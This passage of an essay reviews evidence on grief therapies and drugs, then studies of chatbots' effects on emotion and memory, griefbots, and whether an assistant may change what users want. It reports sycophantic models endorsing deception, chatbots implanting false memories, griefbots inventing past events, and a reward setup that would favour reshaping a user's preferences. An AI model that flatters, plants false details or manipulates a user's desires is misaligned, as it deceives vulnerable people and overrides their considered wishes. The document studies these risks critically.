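| Therapy and placebo | 82.5% | 6.7% |
| Therapy and citalopram | 83.7% | 3.5% |

Among people taking the placebo, therapy produced one extra recovery of this kind for about every four people treated. In questionnaires, those who had therapy also reported fewer grief symptoms, less avoidance and less trouble with work and relationships. Their grief scores, on a scale that goes up to 76, fell about eight points more than those of people who had only the placebo. But under the trial's rules, someone who started out extremely ill could be rated "much improved" and still have marked symptoms.

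Citalopram added almost nothing to the therapy's effect on grief, though it reduced depression by about two extra points on a 27-point scale. Without therapy, it did better than placebo, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Shear and colleagues don't rule out a benefit, because regulators lowered the maximum dose during the trial and more people than expected missed their assessments.

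More than half of these people got much better with a placebo and regular visits to someone kind who understood grief, even though many had been grieving for years. The trial had no group without visits, so time or hope may explain some of the improvement, but the result suggests that a good family doctor could help a lot where no grief therapist is available.

Results varied somewhat with the cause of death. Zisook, Shear and Reynolds (2018) found that 64% of people bereaved by suicide were much improved after the therapy, compared with 84% after natural deaths and 93% after accidents or homicides. On the other measures, including symptoms and avoidance, they improved about as much as the other groups. Na, Adhikari and colleagues (2021), in *Posttraumatic Distress Symptoms and Their Response to Treatment*, found that the therapy also reduced post-traumatic symptoms, while citalopram did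 not.

### Therapies that leave the death alone

People might improve in grief therapy simply because they spend months with an attentive professional. To test this, researchers have to compare grief therapy with another serious therapy. Columbia University reports that in an earlier trial with older adults, more than twice as many people responded to complicated grief treatment as to interpersonal therapy, an established treatment for depression.

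Two trials from 2024 found smaller differences. Rita Rosner and colleagues randomly assigned 212 people in Germany to grief-focused cognitive behavioural therapy or to present-centred therapy, which addresses current problems without revisiting the death. Rosner, Rimane and colleagues (2018) explain in *Treating prolonged grief disorder with prolonged grief-specific cognitive behavioral therapy* that an earlier, small trial had suggested that getting people active again might be enough.

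The main outcome was the severity of prolonged grief disorder, rated by people who didn't know which therapy each participant had received. According to HealthDay's *Integrative CBT for Prolonged Grief Beats Present-Centered Therapy* (2024), grief just after treatment was less severe in the grief-focused group by 0.31 of a standard deviation, a fairly small difference. A year after the start, the groups no longer clearly differed in grief, though the grief-focused group had less depression. Both groups had improved by well over one standard deviation.

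Bryant and colleagues compared grief-focused therapy with mindfulness-based therapy, which teaches people to notice and tolerate painful thoughts and feelings. Each of the 100 participants had 11 weekly sessions of 90 minutes. MDedge's *CBT Tops Mindfulness Therapy for Prolonged Grief Disorder* reports that the two groups did about equally well at first. Six months later, the grief-focused group scored 7.1 points lower on a grief questionnaire that runs from 11 to 55, and was also less depressed.

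The advantage of focusing on grief shrank with time in Rosner's trial, which compared it with present-centred therapy, but grew in Bryant's, which compared it with meditation. The difference may be due to chance, or present-centred therapy may prepare people better for everyday life than meditation does. Neither trial had an untreated group, so we can't tell how much people would have improved without treatment.

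In a 2024 meta-analysis, Katrine Komischke-Konnerup and colleagues pooled 22 trials of grief-focused cognitive behavioural therapy. People who received the therapy had less severe grief afterwards than comparison groups, by about 0.65 of a standard deviation. This is a moderate benefit, though some of the comparison groups were on waiting lists.

For someone with prolonged grief disorder, facing the death directly is probably the best choice, but it isn't the only one that works. According to MDedge, 15% to 25% of people offered grief-focused therapy decline it because they don't want to concentrate on such painful feelings. They could reasonably try a therapy that doesn't focus on the death.

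### Counselling for everyone

In 2008 Joseph Currier, Robert Neimeyer and Jeffrey Berman reviewed 61 controlled studies of help for the bereaved. Programmes open to anyone who had lost someone did no better than the passage of time. Programmes for people at higher risk had a small benefit that didn't last, and those for people who were already struggling worked best.

Studies of people bereaved by suicide show how counselling can look more effective than it is. *Grief interventions for people bereaved by suicide* describes an eight-week support group whose members' grief eased, while grief in a comparison group did not. But the researchers hadn't assigned people at random or allowed for differences between the groups at the start. A sounder, randomised trial of another programme found no effect on ordinary grief.

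Some critics went further and said that counselling harms people. A widely repeated claim was that 38% of clients would have done better without it. In 2007, Dale Larson and William Hoyt traced this figure to an unpublished dissertation and found that the statistical method behind it was unsound. For most mourners, unnecessary counselling probably wastes time and money, and it may make them think they are coping badly.

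*Care of Bereaved Persons* (Ahluwalia, Bandini and Maglione, 2026), the largest recent review, supports focusing help where people need it. It examined trials of help ranging from psychotherapy to art classes. HealthDay's *Psychotherapy Can Improve Grief Disorder for Bereaved Persons* (2026) reports that individual psychotherapy improved grief disorder, grief and depression, though many of the 169 randomised trials were at substantial risk of bias. Support groups led by an expert may ease depression. The evidence for drugs, peer support, self-help and writing was conflicting or too thin, or showed no benefit, according to Epocrates, a medical reference service. Only 15 of the trials involved children, so the review offers little guidance for helping the widow's nine-year-old son.

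Medical Dialogues' *Psychotherapy emerges as top treatment for grief, review finds* describes an editorial published with the review. The editorial argued that caring for the bereaved involves more than relieving symptoms, and that doctors should also be companions. Trials that count symptoms would miss much of what a companion gives. The widow may be glad for the rest of her life that someone sat with her in the first week, even if it made no difference to her symptom score at six months.

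### Sedatives and antidepressants

Doctors have long given sedatives to the newly bereaved, and some people worry that these drugs postpone grief. In 2001, James Warner and colleagues tested this by giving 30 recently bereaved people either diazepam (Valium) or a placebo. They found no sign that the drug helped or hindered grief, but a trial this small could easily miss an effect in either direction. Even if diazepam doesn't delay grief, there are good reasons to use it sparingly, because it is addictive and makes older people more likely to fall.

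Older antidepressants have had much the same results as citalopram. In 1999 Charles Reynolds and colleagues treated older people who had become depressed after a death. Nortriptyline relieved their depression better than a placebo did, but not their grief.

These results may reassure anyone who fears that an antidepressant would take away their sorrow for the dead. If a bereaved person is also depressed, the drug may restore sleep, appetite and some interest in life without much changing their longing for the person who died. That is close to the modest version of Menand's pill, which few people would object to.

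### Naltrexone and the addiction theory of grief

Gang, Kocsis and colleagues (2021) wanted a drug that would act on the longing itself. In *Naltrexone treatment for prolonged grief disorder*, they suggest that the disorder resembles addiction. On this theory, being with a loved one releases the brain's own opioids, which trigger dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward. After a death, memories of the person still bring some of that reward, so the mourner keeps craving someone who can't come back. Brain scans of people with severe grief have shown activity in regions that are also important in addiction.

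Naltrexone blocks opioid receptors and reduces craving in people dependent on alcohol. Gang and colleagues hoped it would weaken the yearning by making memories of the dead less rewarding. They also hoped it would work faster than antidepressants or therapy, which matters because people with the disorder have a higher risk of suicide.

The brain scans only weakly support the theory. Reward regions respond to many things people love, so activity there doesn't show that a widow is addicted to her husband. Mourners also differ from the many heavy drinkers who wish they didn't want alcohol. A mourner may want relief from the pain and still be horrified at the thought of no longer missing her husband.

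Eisma warned that the drug could make people feel less close to the living. Gang and colleagues expected this effect, and wrote that naltrexone would "dampen the benefits of social bonding". In earlier studies, healthy volunteers had felt less connected to the people closest to them when they took it. The planned trial would therefore have measured how close participants felt both to the dead person and to their friends and family. If grief had eased because participants cared less about everyone, even supporters of Menand's pill would have refused the drug.

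Two trials of naltrexone for prolonged grief disorder enrolled too few people to show whether the drug relieves grief or whether it weakens attachment. In the first, researchers planned to give 48 people either 50 milligrams of naltrexone a day or a placebo for eight weeks. They stopped after enrolling nine because too few people joined, according to the trial's registry entry, *Naltrexone Treatment for Prolonged Grief Disorder (PGD)*. Texas Tech University then began a very similar trial, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Naltrexone for Prolonged Grief Disorder (NPGD)* lists as terminated with seven participants. The low enrollment doesn't show that mourners rejected the idea of taking naltrexone, because the trials excluded many people, including anyone who had recently started therapy or an antidepressant.

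### A hundred widows and widowers

Suppose that 100 older people lose a husband or wife, mostly to illness, and that their grief follows the same course as in Aarhus. About 64 will never have many symptoms, and another 20 will have a moderate number all year. Around 15 will be grieving severely at two months, but about eight of those will be much better by the end of the year without special treatment. The other seven will still be grieving severely and will probably need therapy, as may a few of the 20 with moderate symptoms.

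Treating those seven with Shear's therapy would take 112 sessions. If they responded like the people in her trial, about six would be much improved afterwards, compared with about four if they received only sympathetic visits and a placebo. One or two might refuse to revisit the death, and they could try present-centred therapy instead.

Offering the same therapy to all 100 people three weeks after a death would take 1,600 sessions. Most people would feel better a year later, and many would thank their therapist, although they would have recovered just as well without therapy. The trials of grief therapy recruited people at least six months after a death, so they don't show how repeatedly describing the death would affect someone after three weeks. Early debriefing harmed some accident victims, which is a reason for caution. In a city with few therapists, treating the 64 people who don't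 need help might also delay treatment for the seven who need it most.

A middle course would be to check on everyone at two months and offer therapy to the 15 with severe grief. This would take 240 sessions, about half of them for people who would have recovered without therapy. *Prolonged grief disorder in DSM-5-TR* (Boelen and Lenferink, 2021) cites evidence that severe grief in the first year predicts lasting grief, and suggests that early treatment might prevent it. But *AHRQ*, the National Coalition for Hospice and Palliative Care's summary of an American government review, reports that there is too little research to judge how accurately screening picks out the right people. It would be cheaper to check on the 15 again at six months before offering therapy, and to treat sooner anyone who was suicidal or couldn't cope.

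Among 100 parents whose children had died suddenly, far more would still be in severe grief after a year. Most of them would be unlikely to recover while a service waited.

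## What AI does to feelings and memories

A year after losing a husband or wife, about 7% of people would still need a grief therapist. Many places have too few therapists, but a chatbot can reply immediately. Most people who turn to a chatbot in distress want to feel better, and researchers have begun to measure whether they do. Researchers have also found that some people come to rely on the chatbot and some end up with false memories.

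### Kinder interpretations

People who aren't upset tend to rate language models as good at reappraisal, which means finding a better way of looking at a situation. In 2024, the psychologist Amit Goldenberg and colleagues described unpleasant situations to people and to GPT-4, a leading model at the time, and asked them to reappraise each one. Readers rated GPT-4's reinterpretations higher than people's on most of the qualities the researchers measured. Offering people money to do better made little difference. But a comforting view of a death is much harder to accept for someone who is grieving than for a reader who isn't.

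Ashish Sharma and colleagues tested a reappraisal tool on visitors to the website of Mental Health America, a charity. Visitors typed in a distressing thought of their own and what had prompted it. A language model suggested how the thought might be distorted and offered other ways of seeing the situation, which visitors could rewrite. Of 15,531 people, 67% felt the emotion less strongly afterwards. The study had no untreated comparison group, so some of the relief may have come from writing the thought down. It also ended with the session, so it didn't measure whether the relief lasted. In an earlier experiment, the team found that people preferred sympathetic or specific reinterpretations to very positive ones. The widow would probably get more from being reminded that she had sat up for three nights than from being told that every ending is a beginning.

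A reinterpretation can also be comforting because it is wrong. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when the users described deceiving or harming someone. The researchers then had participants discuss a real quarrel with either a flattering model or a more candid one. The flattering model left people surer that they had been right and less willing to make up, though they had only wanted a view of the quarrel. They still thought its answers were better.

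An agreeable chatbot can also strengthen a painful belief. According to ScienceBlog, the philosopher Lucy Osler warns that chatbots may affirm a user's false beliefs and then build on them. Suppose the widow writes that she deserted her husband, and the chatbot gently helps her forgive herself. She may feel better that night, but the chatbot has affirmed her belief that she did something wrong.

### Chatbots as therapists

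The best-known trial of a therapy chatbot built on a language model tested Therabot, which Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues developed at Dartmouth College. They recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half used Therabot for four weeks, and the others stayed on a waiting list.

On a 27-point scale, depression fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 on the waiting list. Four weeks later, the total falls were 7.9 and 4.2 points. Anxiety also improved more with Therabot. The result is encouraging, though comparison with a waiting list tends to make a treatment look more effective, as it does in trials of trauma therapy. Staff also read the conversations and stepped in when someone seemed to be in danger or Therabot had given an unsuitable reply. No staff would do this for the widow if she used an ordinary assistant.

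In a 2025 study, Liana Spytska assigned 104 Ukrainian women with anxiety disorders, all living in war zones, to eight weeks with either a chatbot or a therapist. Anxiety fell less with the chatbot (30% to 35%) than with the therapist (45% to 50%). The study had no untreated group, so it can't show how much the women would have improved without treatment. If the chatbot did cause the smaller improvement, it might still be well worth having for a woman who can't reach a therapist.

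Lennart Luettgau and colleagues tested something closer to how most people use AI, bringing a problem to a general-purpose assistant. In their 2025 trial, 2,302 people in Britain talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. One group discussed their health, career or relationships, and the other discussed their hobbies. Three-quarters of the first group later said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, but two to three weeks after the conversation, that group was no better off than the group that had discussed hobbies.

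These results may be compatible, because Therabot's users had weeks of structured treatment for a recognised problem, while Luettgau's participants had one conversation and were mostly not ill. But none of these trials tested treatments for grief or PTSD, and the longest followed people for only eight weeks. The trials of grief therapy followed people for months after treatment ended, and in one of them the difference between two therapies appeared only during that follow-up.

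### Loneliness and reliance

Talking to a chatbot can make people less lonely for a while. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that a session with an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. They measured loneliness right after the session, so this result doesn't show how long the relief lasts.

In 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, practical or open-ended conversations. People who used it for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people. But participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people have more reason to keep talking, so this doesn't prove that chatbots cause loneliness, although it is often quoted as proof.

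The factors that the researchers assigned at random had small, mixed effects. People assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones, but less dependent on the chatbot. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the participants would have been better off without one.

In month-long trials with 3,532 people, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot encouraged users to form a relationship with it, for instance by acting like a friend. People enjoyed talking to such a chatbot less as the weeks passed, but some signs of attachment persisted. A month of use brought no detectable benefit to their emotional or social health. This is better evidence of a problem than Fang's comparison, because the researchers controlled how the chatbot behaved. The results suggest that wanting to go back to a chatbot is a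 poor sign that it is helping.

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these trials. The newer models may give better advice, but they may also be harder to stop using. Developers have written rules against encouraging reliance, but those rules are not evidence of how users fare.

### Pictures that change what people remember

An edited photograph can alter a memory without any discussion of the event. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 200 adults in the United States. Participants had two minutes to view 24 images, including travel snapshots, a wedding and news pictures, and then played Pac-Man for two minutes.

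Next, the participants went through a second set of 24, which differed between four groups of about 50. In two groups, AI had altered 12 of the images by changing a woman's expression, removing soldiers' uniforms or adding a stop sign. Two groups saw five-second AI videos instead of still images. The researchers then asked everyone about the originals, for example whether the bride had been smiling, and counted a wrong answer as a false memory.

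| What people saw the second time | False memories, out of 12 | Average confidence in them, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The original images | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Videos made from the originals | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Edited images | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| Videos made from edited images | 4.6 | 5.4 |

People who saw videos of edited images made about twice as many mistakes as people who saw the originals again, and were more confident in their mistakes. Changes to people caused the most errors, and the video group got 45% of answers about those changes wrong. The groups did about equally well on the 12 images that AI had not edited, so the extra mistakes probably came from the edits.

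Every group saw images labelled as enhanced. The label evidently didn't prevent the errors, but there was no unlabelled group to show whether it reduced them.

The experiment tested weak memories. Participants saw each picture for about five seconds, had no connection with the people in it, and answered questions a few minutes later. Some may have mixed up the two versions without forming a lasting belief about the first. Someone's memory of a wedding they attended would be much harder to change than their memory of a stranger's wedding on a screen.

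### Conversations that change what people remember

Leading questions can distort a witness's memory, and a chatbot can ask them. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) describes an experiment in which 200 people watched a video of a robbery. Some then answered a survey, some answered a chatbot with a fixed script, and some talked to a chatbot running on a language model. A control group had no misleading interview. Five of the questions contained false information. One asked about a camera outside the shop where the robbers parked their car, although they had arrived on foot.

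According to *AI-Implanted False Memories*, a set of notes on the study, the language model produced more than three times as many immediate false memories as the control condition and 1.7 times as many as the survey. It misled people on about 36% of the questions. A week later, these people had about as many false memories and were still more confident in them than the control group was in its own.

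The survey contained the same misleading questions, so the conversation must have had an additional effect. One likely cause is that the chatbot agreed with people's answers and elaborated on them. Earlier research on human interviewers found that witnesses are more likely to remember a guess as fact if they are told it was right. A chatbot that confirms whatever the widow says about her husband's last night could have the same effect, even if it never asks a leading question.

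For *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) gave 180 people an article. Some then read an honest or misleading summary of it, or discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) points out that the researchers tested people immediately, on material that meant nothing to them personally. Outside the laboratory, people can also check more than one source.

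The researchers in both chatbot experiments planted falsehoods deliberately, but ordinary AI tools introduce many by accident. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports a September 2026 study by Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno, who asked two consumer AI systems for neutral summaries of two very similar 25-second animations in which a car hits a pedestrian. Of the 20 summaries, 19 did not mention that the car had hit anyone. When people who had watched an animation read a summary with a wrong detail, their memories shifted towards the summary.

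So an assistant could change a person's memory even when the request has nothing to do with memory. If the widow asked an assistant to condense her hospital diary into something short enough to reread, the summary might put the doctor's warning on the wrong day. After a few readings, she might remember the warning as having come on that day.

### A former wife on the beach

Suppose a divorced man asks an assistant to remove his ex-wife from the family's holiday photos. He wants to hang them in the hall and see his daughter on the beach without feeling a jolt every time he passes.

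He would probably get some of the relief he asked for, because everyday objects trigger many unwanted memories and this would remove one from his wall. But these experiments didn't measure relief, and a gap beside his daughter might remind him of his wife just as much.

The edit might also change what he remembers. He is very unlikely to forget that he was married or that his wife came on holiday, but he might more easily forget a detail, such as who was holding their daughter's hand or whether all three of them went to the beach that day. The software also has to generate sand to fill the space where his wife stood. Animating the picture would add movements that never happened, and in the experiment, videos of edited images caused the most errors.

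An older study shows that pictures from a person's own life can have much larger effects. In 2002, Kimberley Wade and colleagues put childhood photographs of 20 people into a picture of a hot-air balloon. After three interviews, half remembered at least part of a balloon ride they had never taken. But the interviewers had encouraged them to imagine the ride, and the study added a false event to their early childhood, whereas the divorced man would be removing someone from a holiday he took as an adult.

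He also knows about the edit because he asked for it, which may protect him at first. Pataranutaporn and colleagues expect that people may eventually forget their own edits and misremember the event, but they left this for future research. They also didn't test what happens when someone walks past the same altered picture every day for ten years, or when the missing person appears in thousands of the viewer's other memories.

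His daughter is at greater risk. If she was four on that beach, the photograph may one day be most of what she has left of the holiday, and nobody may tell her that it once included her mother. She would then be much more like the people in the experiment, who saw altered pictures without knowing what had changed. Her father wanted to feel less pain in the hall, and the edit could achieve that but also make her lose a memory of her mother that neither of them meant to give up.

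### A scarf on a windy day

A griefbot can comfort people, keep them company and make new claims about the past, all at once. *Remember You* (Li and Lan, 2026) reports interviews with 26 people in China who had talked to one for at least a month. Most hadn't bought a special product. Seventeen had used Doubao, a general-purpose assistant, and described the dead person to it.

Many got what they wanted from the simulations. One woman had felt guilty for thinking that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. She talked about it with the simulation and felt forgiven, although she knew it wasn't real. Another turned to her simulated grandfather after a friend told her that what was done was done. A third called the griefbot a crutch that could hold her up for a moment.

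Some griefbot users wanted a better version of the person they had lost. One woman said she was gradually forgetting how stubborn and stern her father had been, because she didn't want him to become like that. She partly chose this change, since she decided what to tell the griefbot and corrected it when it sounded wrong. But her father's sternness is part of her past, and a life story that leaves it out is less accurate, which matters on some accounts of authenticity.

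A griefbot made one user doubt her own memory, though nobody had asked it to change anything. The 29-year-old woman showed an old photograph to a simulation of her dead grandmother. It replied that the day had been very windy, and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. The woman couldn't remember this. She wondered whether she had forgotten it or the griefbot had made it up, and she couldn't find out because only her grandmother could have told her.

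This woman noticed the problem, but interviews are bad at finding people who didn't, because someone who had accepted the scarf as a real memory would have no reason to mention it. So the study shows that a griefbot can raise a doubt about the past, but not how often one creates a belief. Li and Lan also had no comparison group, recruited people online and didn't measure whether anyone's grief improved.

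### What makes a simulation feel right

*Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the scarf was so hard to dismiss. The researchers asked 16 people to talk to two simulations of someone they had lost. One spoke as the dead person ("I love tulips") and the other about them ("Her favourite flower was the tulip"). GPT-4 wrote the replies, and a researcher from the University of Colorado lightly edited them before passing them on.

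Most people found the first-person version more vivid. One man felt that he was really talking to his grandfather, and one woman thanked her grandmother for keeping a promise to visit her after death. Others found it too real and preferred the distance of the third person. But many participants called the third-person narrator "grandma" or "grandpa" anyway, so changing the pronoun may not be enough to keep users at a safe distance.

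Participants cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether it was correct. For one man, the illusion was ruined by a single greeting that his stepfather would never have used, even though the simulation had his background right. A woman noticed Spanish endearments that her grandmother wouldn't have said.

The simulations were given only a short description of the person and a few remarks at the start of the session. The man who felt his grandfather's presence was therefore responding to a general-purpose model and a few lines of notes. That feeling can be comforting, but it is almost no evidence that what the simulation tells him is true.

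King's College London's *Can you really talk to the dead using AI* reports that researchers tried services that simulate dead people on themselves, and found that the results felt more artificial the more they personalised them. One simulation answered a question about its own death with emojis and suggested a more cheerful topic.

Several of Manning's participants worried about what would happen if they kept using the voice. One woman feared that she would come to rely on it, and that her brother might never stop questioning it. A man doubted he would like the person he became if he used it all the time. These are predictions from people who had spent about 20 minutes with each version. Only two participants had been bereaved for less than a year, and none had lost a husband, wife or child, so the widow might react much more strongly.

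### Ward on mnemonic distortion

The philosopher Helena Ward calls the scarf problem *mnemonic distortion* in "Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion" (*Philosophy & Technology*, November 2026). It happens when a simulation misrepresents a dead person and the mistake becomes part of how someone remembers them. The mistake may add to real memories or, in the worst case, replace them. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) sets out her argument.

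Ward accepts that memory is never a perfect record. People change their memories of the dead when they imagine a conversation with them or hear a brother's version of an old argument. She thinks griefbots carry a special risk because of what she calls *boundary conflation*. A griefbot may repeat something the dead person wrote, guess at what they would have thought, or invent an event, all in the same voice.

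She compares this to reading a biography of an author whose life you know well. Much of it is familiar and accurate, so you trust the rest. If the biographer invented some passages without marking them, you will probably believe a few. Similarly, a griefbot that gets the grandmother's way of scolding right makes the scarf easier to believe.

Ward adds three reasons why mourners are especially likely to be misled. People overestimate how accurate language models are, they trust something that answers them more than something that doesn't, and grief makes it harder to think clearly. She also rejects the defence that users only want to feel close to the dead, because someone who asks a simulated father about today's news will form an idea of what he would have said, whether or not they wanted information.

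The argument about how griefbots could distort memories is persuasive. The experiments with chatbots and summaries support the first step, since people absorb false details from a source that seems knowledgeable. Manning's study supports another step, because people who listen for the right tone may not be checking the facts. But nobody has yet compared mourners' memories before and after months of using a griefbot, so the size of the effect is unknown.

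Ward says that distortion depends on design and isn't inevitable. A griefbot could quote only real messages, with their dates, and decline to describe events that nobody had told it about. Such a griefbot would never have produced the scarf. But it would be much more like a searchable archive, and people who want their grandmother to answer them might prefer a product that invents things. A company that sells the feeling of presence therefore has a commercial reason not to remove the risk of distortion.

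### Keeping a bond or filling a gap

Many healthy mourners keep a bond with the dead, so talking to a griefbot, a chatbot that simulates the dead person, isn't necessarily a bad sign. *On Grief and Griefbots* treats grief as a kind of learning. After years with someone, the brain expects them to be there, so a widow may still want to call her husband at lunchtime. She has to learn slowly that he won't answer, and a griefbot that answers in his place could interfere with that learning.

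The same essay also describes a possible benefit, which is that a griefbot might remind the widow what she was like with her husband in a way a photograph of him can't. If he used to tease her out of her worries, an occasional conversation in his style might bring back that side of her. The essay recommends using a griefbot with some detachment, to remember what she loved without expecting him back.

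Hatherley and colleagues think a therapist could help people keep that detachment. They compare a griefbot to an actor who has studied a part, and the mourner to someone who joins in the play. They propose adding a simulation to the empty-chair exercise, in which a mourner imagines the dead person sitting opposite and talks to them. They also suggest that a patient might build the simulation with a therapist as a form of art therapy, like making a scrapbook. They don't claim that these uses work yet, and they call for studies of their safety and effectiveness.

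The success of existing grief therapy doesn't settle this. In Shear's treatment, the man supplies his wife's answers himself, drawing on his knowledge of her. A griefbot would generate her answers, which might surprise him in a useful way or give him an apology she would never have made. Building the simulation seems less risky than talking to it, because building it mostly involves choosing real messages and stories. A therapist could also ask him the following week whether he had begun to treat anything it made up as a memory.

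It can be hard to stay detached. Hatherley and colleagues describe Rebecca Nolan, who was building a simulation of her father when she learned that her mother was dying. She was wary of the project, but part of her hoped that if it worked, she wouldn't have to lose her mother as well.

Other philosophers object that griefbots replace the dead. *Digital Replacement of the Dead* (Buben, 2025) distinguishes recollection, which keeps people aware of what they have lost, from replacement, which fills the gap so that they feel the loss less. Patrick Stokes adds that replacing someone treats them as interchangeable with anything that does the same job. But love is for a particular person, and a widow who relied on her husband's advice loved him, not whoever gave her advice.

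Nora Freya Lindemann doubts that griefbots could replace the dead, because she can't imagine one making her forget that her mother had died. Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler argue that users know they are playing a kind of make-believe, and that a griefbot has no life of its own to share with them. Buben replies that a griefbot can replace someone without fooling anyone, since a person can know that her husband is dead and still use a simulation to do what he used to do.

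Buben is right about this, and it makes his worry more realistic than the one Lindemann rejects. But filling a gap isn't always wrong. If the widow's sister starts helping her with the boiler, nobody thinks the widow has betrayed her husband. Buben says the needs of the living matter, and he objects to meeting them at the expense of valuing the dead. By that standard, an evening of make-believe on their anniversary seems harmless, but asking a simulation of him to settle every decision does not.

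Suppose the widow asks it which school their son should go to, because she and her husband always decided such things together. It may give her the company she wants in making a hard choice, but it will also give her an opinion her husband never held. A few years later, she may tell the boy that his father wanted him to go to that school.

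## Which of a person's wishes an assistant should serve

People often want things that conflict, so an assistant can't simply give them what they want. For example, one man's daughter cut off contact with him four years ago, when she was 22. He has kept his old phone number in case she calls, and he writes her a card every birthday, though he has no address for her. On the night of her latest birthday, he can't sleep, and he asks an assistant to make him stop missing her.

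On an ordinary afternoon, though, he would say that he hates the pain but doesn't want to stop missing her, because he loves her and wants to be ready if she comes back. This is his *considered wish*, the one he would still have after calm, informed reflection.

Suppose the assistant could do what he asked, and did. A year later he sleeps well, no longer writes the cards and rarely thinks of her. He is glad he asked and would refuse if someone offered to bring the longing back.

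He wants the change at midnight and approves of it a year later, but his considered wish is not to make it. The change itself produced his later approval, so it would be odd to count that approval in its favour.

### Approval from a changed judge

A person's gratitude after a change can seem to prove that the change was right. In 1975 the psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed what became known as the "thank-you theory". Under this theory, treating some patients against their will is justified partly because they would be grateful once they recovered.

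The father's gratitude is much weaker evidence, because the change removed the attachment that made him object. Now that he no longer misses his daughter, he has little reason to mind the change. If gratitude afterward were enough to justify a change, an assistant could justify almost any change that also made him content with it, including making him stop caring about his friends or about whether people tell him the truth.

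A patient's approval of a treatment is better evidence when the treatment itself doesn't guarantee that approval. Stefan Priebe and colleagues interviewed psychiatric patients in England a year after doctors had admitted them to hospital against their will, and reported in 2009 that 40% thought the admission had been justified. Many disagreed, so the treatment didn't guarantee approval, and the views of those who did approve are some evidence.

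It also matters whether the person will have the later wish regardless of what the assistant does. Suppose the father asks the assistant to delete his daughter's old voicemails, but by the weekend he will want to hear them again, whether or not they still exist. He is overlooking that wish, so the assistant should remind him of it. His contentment at no longer missing her is different, because he will feel it only if the assistant causes it.

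Still, later approval must sometimes count. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some choices, such as having a child, change what people value in ways they can't foresee. Few people think parents chose badly just because parenthood changed the standards by which they judge their choice. But most parents already had their own reasons to want a child, whereas the father, on reflection, wants to stay as he is.

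### Arneson's pill and Rawls's bare persons

The philosopher Richard Arneson gave a starker example in *Desire Formation and Human Good* (2006). He imagines that he is devoted to his marriage, family, friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would replace all these desires with desires for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. The new desires are easier to satisfy, so he would get more of what he wanted over his lifetime. If a good life is simply one with more satisfied desires, he should take the pill.

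Most people think he shouldn't. One explanation is that watching television is a worse way to live than doing philosophy, whatever he comes to think of it. But if the pill gave him a passion for reading about science instead, he would have a respectable life and would still have abandoned Sam without regret.

John Rawls had offered a better explanation in *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982), which criticises theories that rank everyone's life on one public scale of satisfaction. He wrote that people who accepted such a ranking would be "bare persons", ready to give up any conviction, loyalty or attachment for a higher place on the scale. If Arneson were like this, he would stay married to Sam only until something more satisfying came along. The father isn't a bare person. He doesn't miss his daughter as a way of being happy, so offering him a better way to be happy is no use.

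Someone might reply that there is nothing wrong with being a bare person. A man may care more about peace of mind than about any relationship, and Rawls's objection doesn't show that he is making a mistake. The objection is a stronger reason to protect people who value their attachments for their own sake.

Some philosophers hold that satisfying the desires people already have benefits them, but creating a new desire and then satisfying it does not. On this view, changing the father would be bad for him, because it would frustrate what he wants now and his new contentment couldn't make up for that.

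This view undervalues new interests. A retired man who comes to love choral singing seems to have gained something, even though he had no earlier desire to sing. A compromise would give new desires some weight, but then a large enough gain in contentment could justify changing the father against his will.

Others might say that the old and new desires are too different to compare. Arneson points out that we would then have no reason, for a friend's sake, to be glad or sorry if the friend swallowed the pill by accident. Anyone who knew Sam would find that hard to accept.

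### Yudkowsky on changing emotions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, gave a more practical reason for caution in his 2009 essay *Changing Emotions*. He thought people underestimated how much else they would have to change to rewire one part of their emotional lives. His main example was a man waking up with a woman's brain. Yudkowsky doubted that if this happened to him, he would call the woman "me", because so much would have changed at once. A gradual change might avoid this, but someone would have to design every intermediate stage so that the person could function throughout.

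He had far more drastic changes in mind than an assistant could make by talking. But the father's longing is also connected to much else in his life. If it vanished overnight, he would find a drawer of birthday cards and wonder why he had written them. If it faded unevenly, he might stop hoping to hear from his daughter but still feel guilty that she left, which would be worse than what he has now.

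### When an assistant can change what people want

Most methods for making AI systems do what people want assume that a person's preferences stay the same. But a system that can influence those preferences can succeed either by satisfying them or by changing them to fit what it provides.

Some invented scores out of ten show how this could happen to the father.

| | Score from the father as he is | Score from the man he would become |
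|---|---|---|
| He goes on missing her | 6 | 3 |
| He stops missing her | 2 | 9 |

The father as he is now gives a six to continuing to miss her and a two to stopping. But if each outcome is scored by the man who would live with it, the unchanged father gives missing her a six and the changed father gives having stopped a nine, so stopping scores higher. A company that trained its assistant on how satisfied users felt months later would reward it for helping him stop, even if no one at the company intended this.

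In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what a system should aim for. One uses the preferences a person starts with, another uses those they end up with, and a third uses those they would have developed without the system. The researchers found that every definition either risked encouraging influence that people wouldn't want or was too cautious.

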